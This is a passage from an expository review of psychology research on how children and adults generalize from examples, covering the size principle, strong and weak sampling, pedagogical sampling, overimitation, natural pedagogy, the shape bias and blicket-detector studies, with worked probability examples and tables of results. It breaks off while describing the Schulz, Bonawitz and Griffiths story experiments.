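When 19 adults saw the examples together, the original result appeared again. They extended the word to 48% of the middle-level matches after one example and 11% after three. The effect reversed when 20 other adults saw the three examples one after another, for a second each. They extended the word to 31% of the matches after one example and 53% after three. In a third experiment, people saw six examples in sequence, which should have narrowed their choices further according to the size principle. They extended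 the word to 52% of the matches, compared with 40% after one example, but the difference was not significant.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the two teams had also differed in less obvious ways. They ran 12 online experiments with 50 adults each, varying whether the examples appeared together, whether people saw the single examples or the sets of three first, whether they reused the same word, and how they grouped the trials. They reproduced both teams' results. The table shows the size of the narrowing in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning a reversal.

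| How the examples appeared | Single examples first | Sets of three first |
|---|---|---|
| together | 1.10 to 1.27 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| one after another | 1.24 to 1.43 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

Order accounted for nearly all the difference. When people saw the single examples first, they narrowed strongly even if the three examples appeared one after another. Spencer and colleagues had shown the sets of three first in their sequential experiments. They had concluded from two separate checks that order did not matter, but the gap between one example and three in those checks was only 8 and 4 percentage points, compared with 38 in their main replication.

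Lewis and Frank think that people who had already seen three green peppers treated a later single green pepper as a fourth example, which would explain why they generalized narrowly from it. But it made no difference whether the single pepper had the same name as the earlier three or a new one, which counts against this explanation. People may have paid little attention to the names. The reversal with sequential examples is also unexplained, and Lewis and Frank call their suggestion about it highly speculative.

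The evidence that adults generalize more narrowly from three similar examples than from one now looks secure. Trial order can't explain the effect in children either, because Xu and Tenenbaum's first experiment with children gave each child single examples or sets of three, but not both. However, this narrowing doesn't prove that people assume strong sampling, meaning that the examples were drawn from the cases the rule covers, because carefully comparing the examples could also produce it. A better test keeps the examples the same and changes how someone picked them.

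### The same sample drawn in different ways

In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested whether infants, aged 15 months on average, would generalize from blue balls that squeaked to a yellow one. An experimenter took blue balls from a clear-fronted box that held both blue and yellow balls, and squeezed each one to make it squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which was silent, and the researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it. An infant who thought all the balls squeaked would have more reason to squeeze it than one who thought only the blue balls did.

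Suppose the experimenter picks three balls that squeak. If only blue balls squeak, all three are certain to be blue, whichever box she picks from. If all balls squeak, the chance that all three are blue is 0.75³, or 0.42, from a box that is three-quarters blue, but only 0.25³, or 0.016, from a box that is one-quarter blue. Three blue balls from the mostly yellow box therefore favour "only blue balls squeak" by 64 to 1. This is the size principle again, because that box holds four times as many balls in total as blue ones.

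| Balls in the box | What the experimenter did | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| mostly blue | picked three blue balls | 80% |
| mostly yellow | picked three blue balls | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| mostly yellow | picked two blue balls | 47% |
| mostly yellow | picked one blue ball | 82% |
| mostly yellow | picked one blue ball and squeezed it six times | 82% |
| mostly yellow | shook three blue balls out of the box | 76% |
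| mostly blue | searched for three blue balls and looked pleased | 73% |

Each condition had 15 to 17 infants. They squeezed the yellow ball less often when the experimenter had picked more blue balls from the mostly yellow box, even though they had seen more squeezing to imitate. Results from the infants who watched her squeeze one ball six times show that the others weren't just tired of squeaking blue balls.

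In the most telling comparison, the experimenter shook the mostly yellow box and three blue balls fell out. The sample was the same as before, but nobody had chosen it, so it no longer indicated which balls squeak, and most infants squeezed the yellow ball. The comparison is flawed because the yellow ball also fell out of the box, whereas earlier the experimenter had picked it out and set it in front of the infant. An infant might expect a ball that arrives in the same way as the squeaky ones to squeak as well. Gweon and colleagues did not run the condition needed to exclude this, in which the experimenter would pick the blue balls from the mostly yellow box by hand and then shake out the yellow one.

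The results also do not show whether infants assume from the start that people select what they pick up, or work out the selection and the rule together. Predictions from a model of the first kind had a correlation of 0.92 with the average number of squeezes, and those from a model of the second kind had a correlation of 0.97. For a model based only on weak sampling, the correlation was −0.07.

These correlations rest on only eight conditions, and the researchers had to choose which hypotheses to give the model. Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, counted more than 7,560 combinations of hypotheses that would each have made a reasonable Bayesian model of the task. With so many possible models, a close fit is weak evidence for any one of them. But the differences between the groups of infants don't depend on the model, and they are hard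 to explain unless infants are sensitive to how a sample relates to the box it came from.

### What people assume when nobody tells them

Adults do not always assume strong sampling. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) studied how people extend a property from some cases to others. Participants followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was made explicit than when sampling was weak or left unspecified, but even with explicit strong sampling they did not follow it consistently.

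People can also hold something between the two assumptions. A learner might believe that each example has a probability θ of coming from the cases the rule covers, and otherwise comes from all *N* possible cases regardless of the rule. An example that fits the rule then has the likelihood

$$P(x \mid h) = \frac{\theta}{|h|} + \frac{1-\theta}{N}$$

Setting θ to 1 gives strong sampling, and setting it to 0 gives weak sampling. In the toy case, after three demonstrations, a learner with equal priors would give "red and left" a probability of 0.80 under strong sampling, 0.70 with θ at 0.5, and 0.33 under weak sampling.

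Psychologists fitted a mixture of this kind to adults' judgments about simple numerical ranges. Most people's answers matched some blend of the two, but the blend varied widely from person to person. Two people with the same priors can therefore see the same three demonstrations and disagree about how far the rule reaches, and an average over many participants may not describe either person's judgment.

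Part of this variation could be reasonable, because samples arise in many ways. In *Sample selection and inductive generalization*, Lawson and Kalish distinguish two that are easily confused. An investigator may look for animals with a certain substance in their blood and find that they are all robins. Or the investigator may decide to examine robins and find that they all have the substance. The examples are identical, but the absence of sparrows suggests that sparrows lack the substance only in the first case, because nobody checked any sparrows in the second. The woman with the toy resembles the second investigator if the red box on the left was the only one she could reach.

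It also matters who chooses the examples. Spencer and colleagues describe another experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum in which people extended a word further when they picked the additional examples themselves than when a knowledgeable teacher did. This makes sense because a learner who doesn't yet know what the word means can't use its meaning to select examples, as a teacher can. A teacher may even choose examples so that the learner will infer the right rule, which is called *pedagogical sampling*.

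### Rules of conduct

People also learn many social and moral rules from a few cases, often from hearing that somebody broke one. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols, Shikhar Kumar and colleagues used the size principle to try to explain why people so often take a rule to forbid an act and not an outcome. A child who sees someone scolded for dropping a wrapper in the park could infer that people must not drop litter, or that they must not let litter lie there. The second rule would also make it wrong to walk past a wrapper somebody else had dropped.

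A rule against both dropping litter and leaving it is broader than a rule against dropping it. If a child only hears about people who dropped litter, the narrower rule becomes more probable with each case. If the broad rule covers twice as many kinds of violation, four cases of dropping favour the narrow rule by 16 to 1, raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.94. In experiments, Nichols and colleagues found that adults inferred a ban on the act when all the sample violations were things somebody had done, and a broader rule when the violations included letting something happen.

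The size principle could explain how people learn to distinguish doing from allowing from ordinary evidence, while other explanations appeal to emotional reactions or an innate moral grammar. But adults already know the distinction, so the experiments show that they can use examples in this way, not that children learn the distinction that way. Strong sampling may also be a poor description of scolding. Parents notice a child who drops a wrapper more easily than one who fails to pick it up, so they might scold mainly for dropping even if their rule covered both.

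No set of examples mentions every act, so learners must also judge the acts that are left out. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (2017), Gerald Gaus and Shaun Nichols report that adults who had learned a set of prohibitions tended to think anything else was allowed, while adults who had learned permissions tended to think anything else was forbidden. They call the first principle "natural liberty" and the second "residual prohibition".

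Both groups could have read their rules differently. A notice that forbids cycling and ball games in a park doesn't state that picnics are allowed, and a person who assumes so may be exploiting a loophole. But if nearly everything were forbidden, a short list of permitted activities would have been more informative than two prohibitions. The size principle alone doesn't support the inference that unlisted activities are allowed, because it treats the listed rules as random draws. The learner has to assume that the notice's writer chose what to mention with a reader in mind.

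## What changes when examples are taken as teaching?

Like the writer of the park notice, a teacher has an audience in mind. Suppose the woman with the toy turns to a child, says "Watch this", and puts the toy in the red box on the left. The toy ends up in the same place as before, but now she seems to have picked that box to teach her rule. Under pedagogical sampling, the learner assumes the teacher chose the example for that purpose, and can ask why she picked that box when others were available.

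### A teacher and a learner who reason about each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, put this assumption into two formulas. The first describes a teacher who wants to convey a rule *h* and considers showing the examples *d*:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

The teacher tends to choose examples that would leave the learner confident of the right rule, and the number α sets how strong this tendency is. If α is zero, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit, which is the same as strong sampling. If α is very large, she always picks the best example. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so the teacher is twice as likely to choose an example that would make the learner twice as confident of the right rule.

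The second formula is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows that the teacher chooses in this way:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \times P(h)$$

Each formula depends on the result of the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who assumes strong sampling, work out what a teacher would show that learner, work out what a learner would conclude from such a teacher, and repeat these steps until the numbers stop changing. The model describes the result this reasoning should reach, and Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people actually go through these rounds.

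In the toy case, suppose the three rules "red", "left" and "red and left" are equally probable at first, and the woman can show only placements that fit her rule. Under strong sampling, a learner who sees one red-left demonstration gives "red and left" a probability of 1/2, and "red" and "left" 1/4 each. If the woman means "red" and wants to teach it to that learner, using the red box on the left would give the learner a confidence of 1/4 in "red", while using the red box on the right would give a confidence of 1, because no other rule allows it. With α at 1, she chooses between them in the ratio 1/4 to 1, so she uses the red box on the left only one time in five. A woman who means "left" also uses it one time in five, while a woman who means "red and left" always uses it, because nothing else fits her rule. After a red-left demonstration, a learner who knows how the woman chooses gives "red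 and left" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/5 + 1/5), or 5/7.

| Rounds of reasoning about a teacher | Chance that a teacher of "red" uses the red box on the left | "red and left" after one such demonstration | "red" after one such demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (strong sampling) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| one | 1/5 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| two | 1/8 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| three | 1/11 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| ten | 1/32 | 0.94 | 0.03 |

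With further rounds, the probability of "red and left" approaches 1. A teacher who meant "red" would have used the red box on the right, so her not using it is evidence against "red". A learner who trusts a teacher can reach a probability of 0.80 after one demonstration, compared with three under strong sampling.

That trust is a problem if the woman cares only about colour and has not noticed that her red box is also on the left. The learner then takes her oversight as deliberate, and the learner's probability for "red", the right answer, falls from 0.33 before the demonstration to 0.14 after one round of reasoning and 0.03 after ten. A learner who assumed weak sampling would have stayed at 0.33.

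These figures illustrate the formulas and do not come from an experiment. They also depend on what else the learner thinks the teacher could have done. If the teacher could also have pointed at a box and shaken her head, she would have had better ways to teach "red and left" than choosing the red box on the left, such as ruling out the red box on the right. One round of reasoning, starting from weak sampling, then raises the probability of "red and left" only from 0.33 to 0.39.

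### Rectangles, lines and switches

To test whether people teach and learn like this, Shafto and colleagues had 73 students play a "rectangle game". Eighteen of them first acted as teachers. They saw a rectangle on a board and marked two points to help someone else find it, and the computer showed whether each point was inside or outside. After correction for area, 87% of the inside points were in the rectangle's corners and 97% of the outside points were close to its edge. Random choice would have spread both kinds evenly.

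Learners saw only the marked points and drew the rectangle they thought was meant. Those who believed a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle drew one with those points near its corners. Other learners picked two points themselves and then found out whether the points were inside. Their rectangles showed no such pattern. The two groups saw different points and also held different beliefs about them, which weakens the comparison.

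A second experiment separated how the examples were chosen from how learners believed they were chosen, by misinforming some of the learners. It used cards called "widgets", each with a line on it, and the lines varied in length. Twenty-eight people each chose three of 27 widgets to teach someone the range of lengths, and nearly half chose a short one, a medium one and a long one. Another 84 people then saw three widgets, either picked by a teacher or selected at random, and rated which other lengths could belong to a widget. In each group, the experimenters told half the learners the truth about how the widgets were chosen and told the other half the opposite.

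People who believed that a teacher had chosen the widgets generalized less broadly, however the widgets were actually chosen. Of all the groups, people who mistook a random selection for teaching accepted the narrowest range of lengths, and people who mistook a teacher's selection for a random one accepted the broadest. A learner who believes that a teacher marked the ends of the range has little reason to go past them. The size principle can't explain the difference, because people believed the examples came from the category in either case.

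A third experiment, with 86 students, used systems of three parts, some of which could switch on others. Teachers chose which two parts to switch on for a learner, and the model's predictions correlated with their choices at 0.94 to 0.97. Learners then saw ambiguous results. For instance, somebody switches on the same part twice, and all three parts come on each time. That part could switch on both of the others directly, or it could start a chain by switching on one that switches on the third. A teacher explaining a chain would have used her second turn on the middle part. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the parts favoured the direct structure more than other learners did.

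The evidence that learners reason their way to such conclusions is less consistent than the evidence that teachers choose good examples. Learners who had not yet taught showed two of the three effects the model predicted in the rectangle game and two of the four in the switching task, while those who had played teacher first showed all of them. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people may remember the examples they would use and recall them later, because the full reasoning is demanding. If so, how much people learn from a teacher may depend on whether they have taught the same kind of thing themselves.

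When people teach, they also tend to choose examples that rule out other interpretations, even without being asked to. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment in which six-year-olds had to teach that dogs have a certain property, and preferred to show a golden retriever, a Dalmatian and a collie rather than three Dalmatians. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked 39 adults to teach rules about strings of characters, such as "starts and ends with a square bracket", using as many examples as they liked. Many gave a string that fitted the rule and then a lightly edited one that did not, for example "[dog]" followed by "dog". Such a pair differs only in the feature that matters. But about 6.6% of the examples had the wrong label, and some people gave only a single example. A learner who expects every example to be carefully chosen would read too much into such examples.

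### Showing and doing

A demonstration usually has a purpose apart from teaching, as when someone showing a child how to tie a shoe also wants the shoe tied. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues studied how the two purposes combine. Sixty people moved a marker across a grid to one of three goals. Some were only told which goal carried the reward, while others also had to show a partner which one it was. One goal could be reached equally well by going up and then right or right and then up, but moves to the right also fitted a different goal. People who were showing took the less ambiguous route more often, on an average of 1.82 of 3 trials for each goal, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. They gave the partner more information than was strictly needed, since arriving at a goal already reveals which one it is.

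In another task, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either harmless or deducted points, and white tiles were always harmless. People who were only doing the task took an efficient path. Such a path can leave it unclear which colours are harmful, since a person who never steps on orange may be avoiding it or may just not have needed to step on it. People who were demonstrating the task walked over several harmless colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and sometimes walked in loops.

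The loops are hard to explain with simple inverse planning, which assumes that people act efficiently. An observer who thinks the walker only wants to reach the goal has to attribute the loops to clumsiness or conclude that she likes orange tiles. If the observer knows that she is showing something, the loops make sense as a message about which colours are safe. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) model the demonstrator as planning both for what an action will do to the world and for what an observer, using ordinary inverse planning, will come to believe.

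Their most telling evidence comes from a grid with green "jumper" tiles that could carry a person over the next tile. The jump worked three times out of four on some rounds and only one time in four on others. Landing on a red tile lost the person 10 points. People who had to show a partner how well the jumpers worked jumped more often than people who were only doing the task, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. A risky jump shows that the person expects to get across, even if it fails, but an observer can learn this only by reasoning about what the person expected. A model in which demonstrators think observers merely count successes and failures predicts more jumps, but not riskier ones.

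Other people then watched the recordings. Demonstrations meant to show the answer raised the odds of a correct judgment about the tile colours by a factor of about 1.5. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. With the jumper tiles, demonstrations meant to show the answer more than doubled the odds of a correct judgment, and telling observers about the demonstrator's intention made no difference. Ho and colleagues point out that with only two possible answers, there was little room for this information to help. Even so, in both experiments better demonstrations helped observers far more than being told about the demonstrator's intention.

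### Taking someone for a teacher who isn't one

A person walks along the pavement beside a lawn, and an onlooker wonders whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is forbidden, she has to use the pavement. If it is allowed and she is simply going somewhere, suppose she is equally likely to use either. Seeing her on the pavement then raises the onlooker's probability of a ban from 1/2 to 2/3. But if she were teaching the onlooker that walking on the grass is allowed, she would walk on it, so an onlooker who believes she is teaching becomes certain of a ban. The example comes from Milli and Dragan (2019), who ask in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who is just acting, or the reverse.

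They prove a general ranking. Write *U*(person, learner) for how well the two do together, where the first entry states what the person is doing and the second what the learner assumes:

$$U(\text{teach}, \text{teach}) \ge U(\text{teach}, \text{act}) \ge U(\text{act}, \text{act}) \ge U(\text{act}, \text{teach})$$

When someone is teaching, a learner who correctly assumes so makes the best use of the examples. A learner who takes the examples at face value still does at least as well as with someone who is not teaching, because a teacher chooses examples that help such a learner. If the person is just acting, the learner who does best is the one who recognizes that. So a learner who misses the teaching does at least as well as one who imagines it.

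The ranking compares final results, not the loss from each mistake. A learner who misses the teaching loses the difference between the first two terms, and one who imagines it loses the difference between the last two. The proof doesn't compare those differences. Missing the teaching ends well partly because the teacher supplied good examples, so whether a learner should assume that examples are teaching also depends on how often people are in fact teaching.

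Milli and Dragan then tried both assumptions on the paths people had taken over the coloured tiles, with computer models as the learners. The learners did worst when they assumed teaching but people were only doing the task, as the proof predicts. Even with people who were trying to teach, the learner that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the one that didn't, though this difference was not significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people asked to show the colours acted more like the model of a teacher than like the model of someone just doing the task. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the learner that assumed teaching still got 90% right, so people must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

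A more realistic model of the teachers did not help. This may be because, as Milli and Dragan show, a model can get better at predicting what people do by capturing habits unrelated to their goal, yet get worse at telling one goal from another. This complicates research on how people infer goals, because psychologists often judge a model of a demonstrator by how well it predicts demonstrations.

### One lesson and three missed discoveries

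Children face this choice all the time, since adults sometimes teach them and sometimes just do things in front of them. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) built a toy with four hidden functions. Pulling a yellow tube made a squeak, pressing a hidden button lit up another tube, a pad played notes, and a pair of black tubes held mirrors. The first experiment included 85 children and the second included 64, all 4 or 5 years old. Most saw only the squeak before they were left to play.

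| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Playtime spent on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| adult teaches the squeak | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| adult teaches the squeak, then breaks off | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| adult finds the squeak by accident | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| no demonstration | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |
| *Second experiment* | | | |
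| adult teaches the child | 3.13 | 52% | 0.50 |
| adult teaches another child nearby | 3.94 | 60% | 0.75 |
| adult teaches the child's parent | 5.31 | 37% | 1.31 |
| adult makes it squeak for her own pleasure | 5.13 | 36% | 1.00 |

Children who had a lesson tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. Bonawitz and colleagues explain this with the same reasoning as in the red-left case. A teacher who knew about the light would have shown it, so a child taught only the squeak can infer that there is nothing else to find. The inference was sensible but wrong, because the experimenter was holding back three functions.

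The interrupted lesson suggests that children explore less after a full lesson because of what they infer about the rest of the toy, and not just because they copy a friendly adult out of obedience or habit. The adult used the same words and gave the same demonstration, then announced that she had to go and write something down. This gave the children a reason to think that the lesson was incomplete, and they explored about as widely as children who had no lesson.

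Children restricted their play after overhearing a lesson to another child, although nobody had addressed them, but not after a lesson to their parent. Bonawitz and colleagues reason that a lesson fits what its audience already knows, and that children expect other children, but not adults, to know about as much as they do. They concede that the children may have paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent. But the children learned the squeak equally well in both cases, so attention probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

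### Copying actions that do nothing

A demonstration can also include unnecessary actions. If an adult taps a box with a stick, slides a bolt and takes out a prize, the tapping and the sliding are confounded. Both came before the prize, so an observer can't tell from the demonstration whether both were needed. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) gave this problem to young chimpanzees and to children aged 3 and 4, using a puzzle box on which some of the demonstrated actions were useless. When the box was opaque, both species copied the useless actions too. When it was transparent, so that those actions could be seen to achieve nothing, the chimpanzees mostly left them out but the children still copied them.

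Psychologists call children's copying of useless actions *overimitation*. In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (2007), Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tried to eliminate it by training preschoolers to point out which of an adult's actions were silly and, in one experiment, telling them to do only what was necessary. The children still copied useless actions on new puzzle boxes. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically take an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object to be causally necessary. The copying declined when the useless action was on a part that wasn't physically connected to the part holding the prize, so children were not just repeating everything they saw.

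Daphna Buchsbaum, Alison Gopnik and colleagues tested whether teaching affects which actions children copy, in *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences Is Influenced by Statistical and Pedagogical Evidence* (2011). Preschoolers watched an adult perform several sequences of actions on a toy. By comparing the sequences, a child could work out that a shorter one might be enough to produce the effect. When the adult seemed not to know how the toy worked, children often left out the extra actions, and some performed short sequences they had seen only as part of longer ones. When she presented herself as a teacher who knew the toy, more of them copied the whole sequence, even though the actions and results were the same. A knowledgeable teacher would presumably have left out any step that did nothing, so it makes sense to copy every step she included.

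Taking a demonstration as teaching can increase overimitation (copying steps that aren't needed), but it is unlikely to be the only cause. In a study by Lyons and colleagues, children kept copying even after an adult had told them to leave out the unnecessary steps. Children may also copy an action because they think it is the proper way to do things, or because they want to please. They could then know that a step is useless and copy it anyway, so their copying would not show which steps they thought were necessary.

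### Natural pedagogy

Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed in *Natural Pedagogy* (2009) that human infants don't have to work out that someone is teaching them, because they are sensitive from the start to signals that someone is addressing them. These signals include eye contact, the sound of their own name and the sing-song speech that adults use with babies. On their account, the signals lead an infant to expect information about a kind of thing, not just about the object in front of them.

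Shafto and colleagues support this with an experiment by József Topál and colleagues (2008) that closely resembles the example of the toy and the boxes. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in container A and lets a 10-month-old find it, then hides it in container B in full view. Infants commonly keep searching in A, which psychologists long treated as a failure of memory or self-control. Topál and colleagues found that infants made this error significantly less often if the adult did not use their name or make eye contact. They suggested that the infants had taken the earlier hidings as a lesson that A is where toys go. That would be a reasonable conclusion, since "the toy is in A now" and "toys belong in A" both fit every earlier hiding.

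Csibra and Gergely's proposal differs from Shafto and colleagues' model of pedagogical sampling, but the two are compatible. The proposal concerns what a learner expects a teacher to convey, which Shafto and colleagues treat as part of the prior. Their model concerns how a teacher picks examples, which affects the likelihood.

Critics doubt that infants need any special readiness for teaching. Cecilia Heyes argued in *Born Pupils?* (2016) that eye contact and baby talk may work by catching an infant's attention and making the situation rewarding, and that children learn to use teaching much as they learn other things. In the hiding experiment, an adult who looks back and forth between the infant and container A might simply strengthen the infant's habit of reaching there. *Is Ostension Any More Than Attention?* (2014), by Joanna Szufnarowska and colleagues, supports this kind of explanation.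 Earlier work had found that 6-month-olds follow an adult's gaze to an object if she first makes eye contact or speaks to them. Szufnarowska and colleagues found that they also follow it after she does something eye-catching that isn't directed at anyone, such as shivering.

In 2008 Jennifer Yoon, Mark Johnson and Csibra reported that 9-month-olds remembered what an object looked like if an adult had addressed them and pointed at it, but remembered where it was if she had only reached for it. If so, when examples confound object and place, being taught would tip infants towards the object. This result also failed to replicate, in two attempts by Priya Silverstein and colleagues (2019). The head-touch experiments are also mixed. Király and colleagues found selective copying only when the adult addressed the infant, while Heimann and colleagues found no selective copying.

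Bonawitz and colleagues' results show that addressing preschoolers directly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lesson to restrict their play. The interrupted lesson included all the usual signals but did not restrict play, whereas the overheard lesson restricted it without any signal to the child who was listening. As Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't refute a theory about infants, because children could start with a simple response to eye contact and later learn what teaching involves. The evidence that 4- and 5-year-olds draw special conclusions from teaching is much firmer than the evidence that babies do.

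The idea that lessons are about kinds also has better support from studies of preschoolers. In an experiment by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman that Ho and colleagues describe, an adult who was tidying up showed children that a wooden block called a "blicket" picked up paperclips magnetically. For some children, she dropped the block on the paperclips and said "Oops!". For others, she placed it there deliberately without addressing them, and for a third group she first said, "Look, watch this." The children then got blickets that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds in the third group tried harder to pick up paperclips with them than those in the other two groups, who tried about equally hard. Three-year-olds showed no such difference, which is hard to reconcile with the view that children are ready from infancy to treat lessons as being about kinds.

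These 4-year-olds explored more after a lesson, whereas the children in Bonawitz and colleagues' study explored less. The two results are consistent if a lesson makes children more confident in what it teaches. The 4-year-olds kept trying to get the taught effect from blickets that could not produce it, while the children in the other study saw little point in looking for effects nobody had taught.

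Butler and Markman (2014), in *Preschoolers use pedagogical cues to guide radical reorganization of category knowledge*, used the same three kinds of evidence to ask what makes something a member of a category. The objects differed in visible features such as colour, and only some were magnetic, so children could group them by how they looked or by what they did. The children reliably grouped them by the hidden function only after an adult demonstrated it for their benefit, not after they simply saw an adult use the magnet on purpose.

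## When do learners go by causes and when by appearance?

Outside experiments like Butler and Markman's, things that look alike usually work alike, so everyday examples tend not to separate appearance from causal power. Psychologists have mainly used object names to study how people choose between the two. For example, a child who has seen one object called a "dax" has to decide what another object must share with it to be a dax too.

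### The shape bias

In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988), Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed 2-year-olds, 3-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar wooden object and called it a "dax". As Scientific American describes the procedure, the researcher then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape as the dax but differed in size or were made of cloth or sponge. Others had the same size and texture but a different shape. The researcher asked "Is this a dax?" about each toy, or held up two and asked which was a dax. At every age, people relied more on shape than on size or texture, a preference called the *shape bias*.

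The bias was stronger at 3 than at 2, and much stronger in adults. Young children also showed it far more when extending a name than when putting together objects that belonged together. Landau and colleagues concluded that it comes from learning language and not from how children see things in general.

One explanation is that the shape bias is a learned association. Many of a child's first nouns, such as "cup" and "ball", name things of similar shape, so hearing a new name may come to draw the child's attention to shape automatically. Lisa Gershkoff-Stowe and Linda Smith tested eight children every three weeks, starting when the children spoke fewer than 25 nouns. According to Nursery World's *Shape and the first hundred nouns*, the children's attention to shape grew as they learned nouns, which could mean that either helps the other. But when psychologists spent seven weeks teaching 17-month-olds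 names for toys grouped by shape, the children began to extend other new names by shape, so learning names can produce the bias.

Another explanation is that children treat shape as a sign of an object's kind. Two- and 3-year-olds also go by shape when asked for another object "of the same kind" without hearing a name, which a link between words and shapes can't easily explain. Infants of 10 months already expect two objects with the same name to make the same sound, even if they look different. The two explanations are compatible, since children could learn from early nouns that shape is a good sign of kind.

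If children use shape only as a clue to what an object is, they should rely on it less when they have better information. Deborah Kemler Nelson and colleagues tested this with 4-year-olds in *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts* (2000). The children more often extended an object's name to things with the same function, rather than things that looked similar overall, when the function plausibly explained the object's visible structure. They also went by function more often when they answered slowly. This suggests that going by shape is a quick default that children can override with some thought.

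The bias also depends on the material and the language. Children extend a new name for a solid object to things of the same shape, but a new name for a paste or gel to things made of the same substance. Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner (1997) found that children learning English and children learning Japanese both went by shape for complex objects such as a lemon squeezer. For a simple lump of solid material, English learners still tended to go by shape, while young Japanese learners had no clear preference. English grammar, unlike Japanese grammar, makes speakers distinguish things they can count from stuff they can't.

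### The blicket detector

Landau and colleagues' toys didn't do anything, so people had little besides appearance to go on. In *Detecting blickets* (2000), Alison Gopnik and David Sobel gave some objects a causal power. They built a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects touch it. A hidden assistant actually controls the box with a switch, so the experimenters can make any object seem to set it off, whatever it looks like.

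*Words, kinds and causal powers* (Gopnik and Nazzi, 2003) describes the experiments, in which children aged 2, 3 and 4 watched an experimenter put four blocks on the machine one at a time. Two of the blocks set it off. The experimenter called one of these a "blicket" and asked for the other blicket. When the blocks all looked the same or all looked different, even the 2-year-olds chose the other block that set off the machine.

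Other sets had two pairs of identical blocks, and only one block in each pair worked. Children were shown a working block called a "blicket" and asked for the other blicket, so they could choose either its lookalike or the other block that worked. The 2-year-olds chose the lookalike most often, then the other working block, then the unrelated block. The 3- and 4-year-olds chose the lookalike and the other working block about equally often. Appearance therefore still strongly influenced 4-year-olds, even though they had just seen the lookalike fail twice.

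The children who did go by the machine were responding to more than an association between the blocks and the music. In a control condition, the experimenter held each block above the machine and, for two of the blocks, pressed the top of the machine with his other hand to set it off. The music still played when he held up those two blocks, but they no longer seemed to cause it. Children in this condition chose by appearance when they could and otherwise chose at random.

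Thierry Nazzi and Gopnik extended the result to a task without names in *Sorting and acting with objects in early childhood*. They asked 30-month-olds which of two objects "goes with" one that had set off the machine. The children chose the object with the same power 78% of the time and correctly picked an object to make the machine work 79% of the time. The 24-month-olds did not show this, though Gopnik and Nazzi caution that the task may have required too much memory and attention.

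Memory explained much of the difference between older and younger preschoolers. In another experiment, Nazzi and Gopnik gave 3½- and 4½-year-olds the conflicting sets and also asked them which blocks had set off the machine.

| What the child did | Age 3½ | Age 4½ |
|---|---|---|
| chose the lookalike, but remembered that it had not worked | about 20% | about 20% |
| chose the lookalike, and wrongly said that it had worked | 46% | 12% |

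The younger children chose by looks about two-thirds of the time and the older ones about a third. Nearly all of this gap came from children who misremembered what the lookalike had done. All the children had done well on a memory check that involved no naming, so they could follow the demonstrations. Gopnik and Nazzi think that younger children expect lookalikes to work alike so strongly that they ignore evidence against it. Alternatively, some children may have chosen the lookalike out of habit and then answered the memory question to match. If Gopnik and Nazzi are right, many of the children who seemed to prefer appearance to causes were wrongly inferring causes from appearance.

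### Fear or food

The children had no particular reason to doubt that a green block could start a machine, but they have firm expectations about other causes. For example, preschoolers tend to assume that an object has to touch a toy to set it off. Kushnir and Gopnik (2007), in *Conditional probability versus spatial contiguity in causal learning*, found that children could overcome this assumption when new evidence showed which objects made the toy work. But the evidence in such experiments is strong, because children see the unlikely cause produce the effect by itself.

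Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths, in *Can Being Scared Cause Tummy Aches?* (2007), tested what happens when the evidence is ambiguous by reading two stories to 80 preschoolers. In one, a deer runs through cattails and a different second place every morning, and gets itchy spots. In the other, a rabbit feels scared about show-and-tell and eats a different food every morning, and gets a tummy ache. If *A* is the repeated event, *B*, *C* and *D* are the changing ones, and *E* is the effect, the mornings run *AB* → *E*, *CA* → *E*, *AD* → *E* and so on for a week. Each afternoon, two other events happen without the effect.

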